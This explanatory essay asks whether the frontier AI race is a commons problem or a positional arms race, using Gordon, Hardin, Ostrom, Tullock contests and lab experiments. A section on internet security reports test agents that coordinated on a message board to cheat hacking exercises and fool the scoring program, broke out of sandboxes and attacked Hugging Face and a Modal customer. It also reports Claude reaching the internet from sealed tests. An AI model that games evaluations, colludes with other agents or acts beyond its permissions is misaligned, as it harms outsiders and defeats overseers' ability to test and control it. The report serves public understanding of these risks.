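# Is the Frontier AI Race a Commons Problem or a Positional Arms Race?

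## What do "commons problem" and "positional arms race" mean?

The frontier AI race is the competition among companies and states to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems before their rivals do. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Several people who run frontier labs call the race dangerous but continue to compete. Economists have two standard models of how rational rivals can end up in this situation. In a commons problem, rivals overuse a resource they share. In a positional arms race, they spend to outrank one another, and their efforts largely cancel out.

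In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. He also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejected a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and conceded that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. The 1,171 lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) blamed competitive pressure for keeping any company or country from slowing down alone.

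Commercial self-interest probably explains part of the behaviour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The two economic models still matter because they show how people could be stuck in the race even if they meant what they said.

The racers in December 2026 are a small group of companies and two governments, those of the United States and China. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the top American companies. Their Chinese rivals include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) presumes that the United States and China would be the parties to a race for superintelligence. According to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging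 for someone to slow the AI race*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America cannot pause because China will not, and that if China pulled ahead "nothing else matters".

### Externalities and Nash equilibrium

Both models rest on the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit of one party's action that falls on others and that the party does not take into account. Robert Frank's *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004) borrows Ronald Coase's example of a factory whose noise ruins the practice of the doctor next door. The factory owner decides how much noise to make based on the factory's profits and ignores the doctor's lost income. Coase argued that if the two could bargain freely, they would find the cheapest solution, whichever of them the law favoured. Externalities cause harm when bargaining is impractical, for instance because there are too many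 parties or because none of them can check that the others keep the deal.

The other idea is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of choices, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. When a whole stadium is standing, anyone who sits down alone sees nothing, so everyone stays standing, even though they would see just as well and be more comfortable if they all sat.

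### The commons

Gordon (1954) worked out the commons problem in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* for a fishery that anyone may enter. As an invented example, suppose a boat costs $200 a day to run. With five boats in a bay, each lands $700 worth of fish a day, and every additional boat lowers each boat's catch by $100. Five boats make a profit of $500 each, or $2,500 together, and a single owner of the bay would stop there. But a sixth skipper can still land $600 worth of fish and make $400, so he joins. The other five lose $100 each, which leaves the group $100 worse off. Boats keep coming until there are ten, when each lands only enough fish to cover its $200 cost and nobody makes a profit.

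Economists call the lost surplus "rent", meaning the income that a resource yields above the cost of working it. Gordon gave this loss as the reason that "fishermen are not wealthy", even though they work some of the richest resources on earth (quoted in Karpoff (2021), *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*). A fisher who foresees the problem cannot fix it alone. Karpoff found an early statement of this in a 1919 report on Alaska's salmon canneries by two US government biologists, who wrote that whatever fish one canner spared for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans".

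The name came later, from *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. Each herdsman keeps the whole gain from one more animal but bears only a fraction of the overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that Hardin acknowledged that a writer named Lloyd had made the point in the 1830s but did not mention Gordon.

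Hardin and Gordon also disagreed about the cause. Hardin blamed free individuals and a growing population on a planet of fixed size, while Gordon blamed the lack of exclusive rights to the fish. Karpoff sides with Gordon, and two of his reasons bear on AI. Two users are enough to start wasting a shared resource, so the small number of frontier labs doesn't prevent waste. Competition for a resource can also use up its value long before the resource runs out.

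Real herders and fishers often make rules together, which Hardin's herdsmen and Gordon's fishers never do. In the 1970s, Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop complained that economists had been confusing property that a community holds and manages in common with resources open to anyone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* then set out eight design principles that she found in lasting, cooperatively managed commons, including clear boundaries around who may use the resource and monitors who answer to the users, according to Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom’s revolutionary ideas halt climate change, improve people’s livelihoods* (2014). Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* (2009) reported that simply letting people talk to one another reduces overharvesting, contrary to game theory's prediction that non-binding talk makes no difference. Her studies of irrigation in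 Nepal and of forests around the world also gave her reason to doubt that governments always manage such resources better than the users do.

*Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) describes some local communities that governed forests and inshore fisheries well over long periods and others that let them degrade. Ostrom attributes much of the difference to trust. Villagers who share an irrigation channel have ways of building trust that competing companies, and especially competing states, may lack.

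### Positional goods and arms races

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term positional good in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on how it compares with what others have. Frank developed the idea into a theory of wasteful competition, and one of his favourite examples is the suit a candidate wears to a job interview. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, Frank (2008) writes that a nice suit is one that compares well with the suits around it. When some candidates start wearing expensive tailored suits, the others look worse by comparison. They can spend more too, or accept a smaller chance of the job. If they all spend more, each has paid extra for the same chance as before. Frank calls the effect of one candidate's purchase on the rest a positional externality. It can happen without envy, since even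 candidates who don't care about clothes are competing for a single job.

Goods differ in how positional they are. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank offers a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house where the neighbours have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where they have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. Most also prefer four weeks of holiday where others get six to two weeks where others get one. They care more about rank in housing than in holidays, so Frank's theory predicts that they will buy too much house and take too little time off.

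Frank argues that a military arms race has the same structure. Each country divides its resources between weapons and domestic consumption. Consuming less than a rival is uncomfortable, but being less well armed could mean losing independence. Each country therefore moves resources into weapons and its rival does the same, so both give up consumption and neither is any safer. The argument depends on countries fearing military inferiority more than lower consumption. If they feared both equally, Frank points out, the fears would offset each other and there would be no arms race.

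A lab divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Competition for rank pushes it towards capability only to the extent that customers, investors and governments reward a lead in capability more than a lead in safety. Amodei hopes to change that balance through what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies also compete on safety.

The full term "positional arms race" comes from *Social norms as positional arms control agreements* (Frank, 1998). Frank defines it as an escalating pattern of "mutually offsetting investments" by rivals whose rewards depend on relative performance. His examples include advertising wars and steroids in sport. Mowshowitz (2026) refers to this escalation in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he objects that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, induces others to race as well.

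### What the models share and where they part

In both models, each rival acts sensibly given what the others are doing, but all of them end up worse off than they would under a limit that bound everyone. The models differ in what causes the harm. On the pasture, it comes from the rivals' total activity, so a herdsman suffers from the number of animals on the grass no matter who owns them. In the interview, it comes from differences between rivals, so the others' spending hurts a candidate only if it changes how they compare.

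The two problems differ in what happens when every rival raises its effort by the same amount. If all the herdsmen add cows, the pasture gets thinner for everyone. If all the candidates buy more expensive suits for the interview, nobody's chances change, and the loss is the money they spent. The problems also differ when one rival holds back while the rest carry on. A herdsman who takes ten cows off the pasture leaves more grass for every animal still on it, including his own. A candidate who wears a cheap suit lowers her own chance of getting the job and raises the other candidates' combined chance by the same amount.

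The AI race could be a commons problem, a positional arms race, or both. It is a commons problem if faster development raises the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every developer, whichever one caused it. Each lab then has a reason to care about the field's combined speed, but when it speeds up, it counts only its own share of the added danger. The race is positional if the largest rewards go to whoever is ahead, so that labs speed up mainly because their rivals do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Fisheries can also combine the two. Karpoff mentions fishers who spend money to get to the best spot first, competing for rank while they deplete a common stock.

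Writers on AI also use three other labels for this race:

- A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.
- A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, so that they arm in response even if nobody wants to attack.
- A public good is something that nobody can be shut out of and that one person's use does not use up, such as a radio signal; people tend to supply too little of it because most of the benefit goes to others.

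Martin calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. The term fits a little loosely, since assurance would not help in a strict prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by defecting even against a partner who is certain to cooperate. More importantly, two herdsmen on a pasture and two candidates for a job can both face a prisoner's dilemma, so the label applies whether the harm comes from the total of what the players do or from the gap between them.

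Governments need to know whether the harm comes from the total or the gap, because a remedy for one can miss the other. If it comes from the total, a regulator can limit or tax the total, and it matters little which lab slows down. If it comes from the gap, a rule that binds only some labs may do little more than change who leads, and reducing what the leader stands to win might achieve more. There was a similar argument over fisheries, where Hardin's diagnosis pointed to coercion and Gordon's to the assignment of rights. Karpoff thinks it is reasonable to connect Hardin's view with decades of American regulation, which in fisheries meant officials dictating boat lengths, net mesh sizes and fishing days.

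## How do the two models work, and where do they coincide?

Economists write both models as games in which each player chooses a level of effort and gets a share of something in proportion to that effort. A herdsman's effort is the number of animals he puts on the pasture. An AI lab's effort could be how fast it makes its models more capable, or how much compute it uses to do so.

### The commons game

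Kotchen and Salant (2009), in *A Free Lunch in the Commons*, set out a standard version. Let xᵢ be the effort of user i, X the total effort of all users, F(X) the harvest that this total yields, and c the cost of one unit of effort. A user who supplies a tenth of the effort takes a tenth of the harvest, so

payoff to user i = (xᵢ / X) × F(X) − c × xᵢ

The harvest per unit of effort, F(X)/X, falls as total effort rises, as the catch per boat did in the fishery example.

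As an invented example, suppose three herdsmen share a pasture, animals cost nothing to keep (c = 0), and X animals yield F(X) = 12X − X² in total. Each animal then yields 12 − X, which is 6 when there are six animals and 3 when there are nine.

The herdsmen do best as a group with six animals, two apiece, which yield a harvest of 36, or 12 each. But if one of them adds a third animal while the others stay at two, he gets 3 × 5 = 15. With a fourth he gets 4 × 4 = 16, the most he can make, and the other two drop to 8 each. The others can reason the same way, and the only stable outcome, the Nash equilibrium, is for each to keep three animals and take 9. A herdsman who then went up to four animals would get 4 × 2 = 8, and one who went down to two would get 2 × 4 = 8. At the equilibrium, each gets a quarter less than the 12 he would get if they all kept two.

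The loss grows with the number of users. A single owner would earn 36 from this pasture. Two herdsmen together earn 32, three earn 27, and ten earn about 12. As the number of users keeps growing, the total approaches zero, as in Gordon's open fishery. A handful of frontier labs would fall between these extremes.

### The contest

Tullock, an economist who studied lobbying, proposed the standard model of a contest in 1980. It works like a raffle. Rivals buy tickets for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of all the tickets sold:

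payoff to rival i = (xᵢ / X) × V − c × xᵢ

Buyers don't get their ticket money back, whether they win or lose. The same formula applies when rivals divide a prize, as companies divide a market, if they care only about their average winnings. Economists have applied it to lawsuits, elections and patent races. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race between AI companies that could end in disaster, and uses a formula from the same family to divide the profits among the companies.

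Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, gives the solution for n identical rivals competing for a prize V when a unit of effort costs 1. Each spends V(n − 1)/n² and nets V/n² on average. With three rivals and a prize of 12, each spends 2.67, for a total of 8, and nets 1.33 on average.

They would do far better if all spent almost nothing. Each would still have a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, which would now be worth almost the full 4. But if each were spending a hundredth of a unit, any one of them could spend a whole unit instead and have a 98 per cent chance of winning, so the low spending would not last.

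Economists call the waste rent dissipation. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, define it as the total cost of competing divided by the value of the prize. In the basic contest with n rivals it equals (n − 1)/n, so two rivals together spend half the prize's value, three spend two thirds and ten spend nine tenths. Commons researchers also use the term, as Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) did in studying rent dissipation in laboratory experiments on shared resources.

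The waste also depends on contest sensitivity, meaning how strongly the chance of winning responds to a lead. In *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, Chung (1996) models this by raising each rival's effort to a power r before calculating the shares. Tullock's raffle has r = 1. When r is 0.5, a lead counts for less, and three rivals use up only a third of a fixed prize, compared with all of it when r is 1.5.

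### One formula for both

The two payoff formulas differ in one term. The commons game has a harvest, F(X), that depends on total effort, while the contest has a fixed prize, V. A contest is therefore a commons game with a constant harvest. Kotchen and Salant call the two kinds of game "isomorphic" in a footnote, meaning that they have the same mathematical structure.

Other economists start with contests and connect them to the commons. *The theory of contests*, a survey, gives the example of a group of workers who divide their output, which is the prize, according to the labour each puts in. Ewerhart (2015), in *Contest success functions*, starts by treating the contest as a common-pool resource problem and from this derives several of the usual formulas for the chance of winning.

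Markets fit the pattern too. In a Cournot market, a few firms each decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose buyers always spend the same total amount, whatever the price. Each firm's revenue is then its share of a fixed sum, exactly as in Tullock's raffle. Menezes and Quiggin (2009), in *Markets for Influence*, credit this result to Okuguchi and Szidarovszky. They add that firms in other markets are in a contest whose prize depends on what they all do.

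In the result closest to AI, Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, identified conditions under which research tournaments and patent races are the same game as Tullock's contest. According to *Strategically equivalent contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2014), the equivalence is strict because the games give players the same incentives and the same expected payoffs.

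So an economist can describe one and the same race as a contest, a market or a commons. To learn whether the racing is wasteful, and why, it helps to split up what a player gains from a little more effort. In the shared formula, the gain per unit has two parts, from which the player subtracts the unit's cost:

gain = (own share) × (change in the total) + (rivals' share) × (average yield per unit)

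"The total" is the harvest or the prize. The first part is the player's share of whatever the extra effort creates or destroys. The second part is what the player takes from the others by claiming a larger share.

On the pasture with nine animals, each herdsman owns a third of the herd. If one of them adds slightly to the herd, the total harvest falls at a rate of 6 per animal, and he bears a third of that loss, or 2. He also gains 2 by enlarging his share, because the others own two thirds of the herd and each animal yields 3. The gain and loss cancel, so he stops there. In the contest, extra effort doesn't change the prize, so there is no such loss. A rival gains 1 from the others by enlarging his share, which offsets the 1 he spends on effort.

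Players therefore compete for shares in both games, as Hardin's herdsmen did for grass. The games differ in how the total changes, and calling a race a "commons" or an "arms race" does not establish how large that change is.

Total effort can also create value. Chung considered contests in which the prize grows as the rivals spend more, as when companies compete for a monopoly on a new product and each one's research adds to what the winner can sell. Mathematically, this is the commons game. In Chung's example, the prize is twice the square root of total effort. The best total is 1, which produces a prize of 2 and leaves a surplus of 1. Three rivals together spend about 2.8, which raises the prize to 3.3 but wastes 44 per cent of the available surplus. Chung proved that with r = 1 rivals always spend too much, even though their effort is useful.

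That conclusion can reverse when a lead gives little advantage. In the same example, if r is below one half, rivals spend too little, because each pays the whole cost of its research but expects only a share of the benefit. Someone who thinks faster AI progress would bring large benefits could therefore accept the contest model and still deny that the race is too fast.

Chowdhury and Sheremeta show that different contests can produce identical behaviour but different payoffs, so an outsider cannot tell which contest rivals are in from their spending alone. For example, two rivals competing for a prize of 12 might each spend 3 and be left with a net gain of 3 on average. If every unit of one rival's effort also does half a unit of damage to the other, whoever wins, neither can reduce the damage it suffers by changing its own effort. Both therefore still spend 3, but each gains only 1.5 on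 average. If each unit of effort instead brings the other rival half a unit of benefit, both again spend 3, and each gains 4.5 on average.

Menezes and Quiggin add that the waste depends on what rivals commit to. In their model, contestants buy influence at a going price. If three contestants each fix a budget, they waste two thirds of the prize, as in Tullock's model. They waste half if they each fix the amount of influence they will buy, and all of it if they bid against one another on price. Estimating the waste in the AI race from Tullock's formula therefore assumes that labs choose budgets and take their rivals' budgets as given.

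### When only leads count

Tullock's formula makes success depend on the ratio between rivals' efforts. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) proposed an alternative in which only the difference counts. With two rivals spending C₁ and C₂, the chance of the first is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and k sets the contest sensitivity. Plotted against C₁, this is an S-shaped curve, steepest where the two efforts are equal. Hirshleifer had warfare in mind, where an army gains most by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger.

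Suppose one lab has put in 100 units of effort and its rival 50. Tullock's formula gives the leader a 67 per cent chance of winning. If both labs add another 100 units, the leader's chance falls to 57 per cent, because its effort is now only a third greater than its rival's instead of double. In the difference form, with k at 0.04, the leader has an 88 per cent chance before and after, since it is still 50 units ahead. If the labs double their efforts instead, the leader's chance stays at 67 per cent in Tullock's formula and rises to 98 per cent in the difference form. "Everyone speeds up equally" therefore leaves the leader's chance unchanged in Tullock's formula if it means by the same proportion, and in the difference form if it means by the same amount.

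Under Hirshleifer's difference form, rivals can also settle on spending nothing. Under Tullock's formula, if neither spends anything, the smallest outlay raises a rival's chance of winning from one half to certainty, so that situation cannot last. Under Hirshleifer's, a small outlay raises the chance only slightly. With a prize of 100 and k at 0.04, the first unit of effort raises a rival's expected winnings by no more than it costs, so both can spend nothing and keep 50 each without any agreement or enforcement.

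One side may also give up. In Hirshleifer's second example, one rival values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 units, and the second does best by spending nothing. The second still has about a 7 per cent chance of winning, worth 6.7, while the first has an expected net gain of 307. When rivals value the prize about equally and the stakes are high, neither outcome is stable, and each does best by varying its effort unpredictably.

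Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited clashes on an open field with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts in which the loser has somewhere to retreat or the winner tires. An AI company that could fall behind and still keep some of its customers would be closer to the second case. The difference form is the purer model of a positional race, because equal additions to everyone's effort raise total effort and change nothing else. But it also shows that a positional race can involve little effort, since rivals use up the value of the prize only if a small lead is worth a lot.

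### What people spend in experiments

These predictions assume players who calculate correctly and care only about money. Laboratory subjects usually spend more than predicted. In the first such experiment, by Millner and Pratt in 1989, pairs of subjects competed for $8. The theory predicted each would spend $2, but on average they spent significantly more. Of the 30 studies in Sheremeta's survey, 28 found significant overspending. The median excess was 72 per cent, and in several studies the subjects lost money on average.

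Some of the excess comes from mistakes. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, and the theory predicted that each would spend 22.5. Subjects who had 60 to spend spent 29.3, while subjects who had 40 spent 21.0, as one would expect if some of them were choosing amounts more or less at random within their budgets. Some of the excess also seems to come from a wish to win. In another experiment, Sheremeta offered a prize of zero at the end of the session, and more than 40 per cent of subjects still paid to compete for it.

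Overspending also rises with the number of players. Lim and colleagues, whose results Sheremeta reports, found an excess of 30 per cent with two players, 61 per cent with four and 230 per cent with nine. Chowdhury and Marini (2024) reanalysed the data from the 30 studies in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* and confirmed the pattern. They also found more overspending in contests played only once, which they attribute to inexperience. All the studies come from five Western countries, and the reanalysis could not weight them by size because the data did not include sample sizes.

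Overconfidence could push in the same direction. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models players who overestimate how much their effort will affect the result. Overconfidence always draws more of them into the contest, and it can lead them to spend more than the prize is worth. But very overconfident players in a small field spend less than they otherwise would, so the theory gives no simple prediction for a race among a few labs whose leaders are all sure of winning.

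Outside the laboratory, companies often spend very little on lobbying compared with what they stand to gain, which economists call the Tullock paradox. Dickson and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both this and the overspending in experiments. If each extra dollar of winnings matters less than the last, people spend a lot relative to small prizes and less relative to large ones. The prizes in the AI race are enormous, so the experiments are weak evidence that AI labs overspend by 72 per cent or any other particular amount.

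Experiments on shared resources have had milder results. *Externalities and common pool licenses* notes that they frequently find little overuse, in some cases because the subjects develop their own rules. This fits Ostrom's findings on users who can talk to each other. It also hints that people may find it easier to restrain themselves when sharing a resource than when competing for a prize, although the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly.

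### Three tests

The shared formula suggests three questions to ask about any race, whatever its participants call it.

1. If everyone speeds up equally, does anyone's payoff change by more than the cost of the extra effort?
2. Does total effort produce anything of value, or destroy it?
3. When one rival holds back, do the others gain through a safer world or through a better rank?

The table gives the answers for the two worked examples, starting from the point where each player has settled on its own best choice.

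| | Commons game | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Every player adds one unit | Each payoff falls from 9 to 0, although effort is free | Each payoff falls by 1, the cost of the unit |
| One player adds one unit | The harvest falls from 27 to 20 | The prize stays at 12 |
| One player gives up one unit | The others gain 6 in all: 5 from a larger harvest and 1 from the player who held back | The others gain 1.14 in all, every bit of it from the player who held back |

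The player who holds back loses in both games, by 1 in the commons and by 0.14 in the contest. The other two players may also respond by doing more. If they do, the herdsmen replace two thirds of the missing animal, and the contestants replace a little over a third of the missing effort. One player's restraint therefore reduces the total by less than the amount withheld, and on these numbers the others offset a larger share of it in the commons.

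The second question needs the most care in a technology race, because effort can create value up to a point and destroy it beyond that. On the pasture, the first six animals add to the harvest and every later one subtracts from it. Two people could agree that AI development works like this but disagree about whether the labs have reached the point where more effort destroys value.

The answers may be mixed for a real race. Suppose that three labs compete for a prize of 12, speed costs each lab 1 per unit, and each unit of their total speed adds 1/24 to the probability of a catastrophe that destroys the prize for all of them. This is still the commons game, with F(X) now equal to the prize multiplied by the probability that it survives. Each lab settles on a speed of 1.78, and the probability of catastrophe is 22 per cent. The example leaves out harm to people outside the three labs, and Gan's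 model of frontier labs treats the hazard much more fully.

If all three labs now speed up by one unit, each loses 1.5. Of this, 1 is its own extra spending, which is the positional waste, and 0.5 is damage to the prize they all hope to win. If one lab slows down by one unit while the others carry on, the other two gain 1.85 between them. Of this, 1.35 is the part of the prize that the cautious lab has given up, and 0.50 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe. Its restraint therefore helps its rivals mainly by improving their rank. When each unit of speed is twice as dangerous and the labs have adjusted to that, the safety part rises to 1 out of 2.67, still less than half.

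## What do rival AI developers share that racing could damage?

The commons model applies only if the labs share something that racing can use up or spoil. Economists classify shared resources by whether one person's use leaves less for everyone else and whether anyone can keep users out. On Hardin's pasture, grass that one cow eats is gone for the others, and nobody can turn a herdsman away. AI developers might share four things of this kind: chips and electricity, safety from catastrophe, the security of the internet, and the goodwill of the public and regulators.

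Chips and electricity fit the idea of a commons worst. Labs compete for a limited supply of both, but chips and power stations have owners, who charge for them and can refuse to sell. When several labs want the same chips, the price rises, which discourages waste and pays manufacturers to make more. The sellers gain what the buyers lose through the higher price, whereas nobody gains the grass that overgrazing destroys. A power grid could become more like a commons if its operator gave out connections in order of application for a low fixed fee, because companies would then have a reason to claim more capacity than they need. The operator could fix that by charging more.

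### The risk of catastrophe

The best argument for the commons model is that a catastrophe caused by any one lab would harm all the labs and everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that each lab has a 1 per cent chance of causing such a disaster in a given year. With two labs, the chance of avoiding a disaster that year is 98 per cent, and with ten labs it is about 90 per cent. Each new lab reduces the safety that the others share, and the existing labs have no way to keep it out.

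One could think of this as a limited budget of tolerable risk. If governments capped the whole field's risk at 1 per cent a year, a lab that used half of the allowance would leave only half for its rivals, just as one boat's catch counts against a fishery's quota. Without a cap, though, there is no allowance to use up, and a lab can keep adding risk no matter how much the others have added.

*AI development is a tragedy of the commons*, a short forum post, compares the labs to people fishing in a pond. A commenter objected that a world free of dangerous AI is hard to treat as a resource, because nobody can say how much of it there is, how use reduces it or how it grows back. The objection seems right, because a lab has no use for the safety it takes away, whereas a herdsman's cow needs the grass it eats. The danger is a by-product of the lab's work, like smoke from a factory. Economists call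 smoke a public bad, the harmful counterpart of a public good, because nobody nearby can escape it.

Several lessons from fisheries still apply after this change. A lab that slows down alone still bears all the lost revenue, while most of the added safety goes to other people. Two labs are still enough to cause the problem. The total still matters, but it is harder to measure. A tonne of cod is the same loss to the fishery whoever lands it, whereas a month of careless AI development might add more risk than a year of careful development. A limit on the field's total speed is therefore a cruder tool than a limit on the total catch.

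Closing a fishery for a few years can restore it because fish breed. If every AI lab stopped for a year, the danger would fall during that year but come back when they restarted, unless someone had used the time to learn how to make AI safer. This is why Amodei thinks a slowdown makes sense now but made little sense in 2023. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI, while an extra year or two with today's models could let researchers learn enough to greatly reduce the risk.

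Fishers also get a warning, because their catches shrink as the stock declines. Labs may get no such warning from their revenues because, as the forum post points out, a more powerful AI system probably makes other people who use it better off, up to some critical point. Gordon's remedy of exclusive rights works only in a modified form. Nobody can own a private share of safety, but a government could sell permits to create risk, as some governments do for air pollution.

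### The security of other people's computers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave them a set of exercises called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text. The agents worked on separate virtual computers and did not have permission to use the internet or contact one another.

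METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research and took no payment from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. An agent that had concluded it could not solve its exercise honestly began leaving messages on an internal server where other agents could read them. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat. Within four hours they worked out how to generate the hidden strings, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to reject answers obviously obtained by cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

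According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They also broke into an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was running. Neither company was involved in the test.

It is harder to say whether racing was to blame. One team at OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant, and testing resumed within days. That could reflect haste or ordinary bad communication. METR's investigation does not settle the question, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response. The investigators also had only six days on OpenAI's premises. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem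 is getting harder* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read the records.

The incident is a clear case of an externality, since one lab's system harmed outsiders, but a weaker example of a commons. Herdsmen who overgraze ruin their own pasture, so they have a reason to make rules for one another's benefit. Most of the known damage here fell on companies that weren't in the race, like the doctor next to Coase's noisy factory. Labs could all agree on rules with one another and still leave outsiders exposed.

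Like a fishery, and unlike catastrophic risk, internet security can run down and recover. Stolen passwords and hijacked servers pile up, but engineers can change the passwords and fix the software. If agents from many labs broke in faster than engineers could make repairs, everyone online would be worse off, including the labs. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The commons model would fit that situation much better than it fits the July attack.

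No lab can prevent this alone. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to be similarly capable of hacking soon. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that companies are fighting a "losing battle" if they only harden their test environments, and she called for rules "enforced uniformly and fairly".

### Public trust and regulators' goodwill

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which its model Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Amodei wrote that every frontier lab should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. If customers and officials also see the labs as one group, an accident at one lab harms the others too.

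*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes an industry's shared reputation as a "reputation commons", which exists when outsiders cannot judge one company's conduct separately from that of its rivals. One careless company then reduces trust in the others, and they cannot easily stop it from benefiting from the industry's good name. Officials may also punish a whole industry because they don't know which companies to blame. For instance, the US government charged all chemical producers for cleaning up toxic waste dumps because it could not tell which ones had contributed to them.

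An accident at one company can also help its rivals, who may gain customers from it. Researchers measure the net effect by comparing rivals' share prices after an accident with the prices they would expect from the movement of the whole stock market. If rivals' shares fall below those expected prices, the damage to the industry's reputation and prospects outweighs what rivals gain in competitive position.

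*A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* (Aktar, 2005) reports that Bowen, Castanias and Daley followed 83 electric utilities after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and found an average loss of 4 per cent after five weeks. Utilities with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power lost 6.6 per cent, and those with reactors from the company that built Three Mile Island lost 6.9 per cent. Investors apparently distinguished between utilities by how closely each resembled the one that had the accident.

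Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, compared 17 utilities that ran their own reactors with 28 that had no nuclear plants, over the 60 weeks before and after the accident. Unlike Bowen and colleagues, they found no significant abnormal losses in either group, although the week-to-week variability of returns roughly doubled in both. But their most careful test also found no significant loss for the plant's owner, which had cut its dividend and warned that it might go bankrupt. A test that missed such a loss could easily have missed a fall of 4 to 7 per cent at other utilities, so Bowen and colleagues' result is more convincing.

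In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King studied how 92 other chemical industry accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, an average accident, which injured three or four workers, cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value within five days. In the five years after Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1 per cent. From 1990, after the industry had started a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, the loss was negligible. As far as Barnett and King could tell, this was not because the memory of Bhopal had faded.

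Responsible Care protected the industry's reputation, but it may not have made the plants safer. It had members meet local officials, give tours and explain their work, and at first no outsider checked that they followed its rules. Earlier studies found that members cut pollution no faster than other companies. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King calls the programme a success "from a financial perspective". AI labs that wanted to protect a shared reputation could likewise reassure the public without slowing down. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves. Walker (2026) writes in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the pledge's rules resembled what the companies were already doing.

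So far, officials have mostly pursued AI labs for their own conduct:

- Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI alone, as Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports.
- A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the attack, and Florida's attorney general asked a court for an injunction against the company.
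- The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but Walker writes that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.
- The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. But Anthropic's own model had attacked three organisations during tests, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

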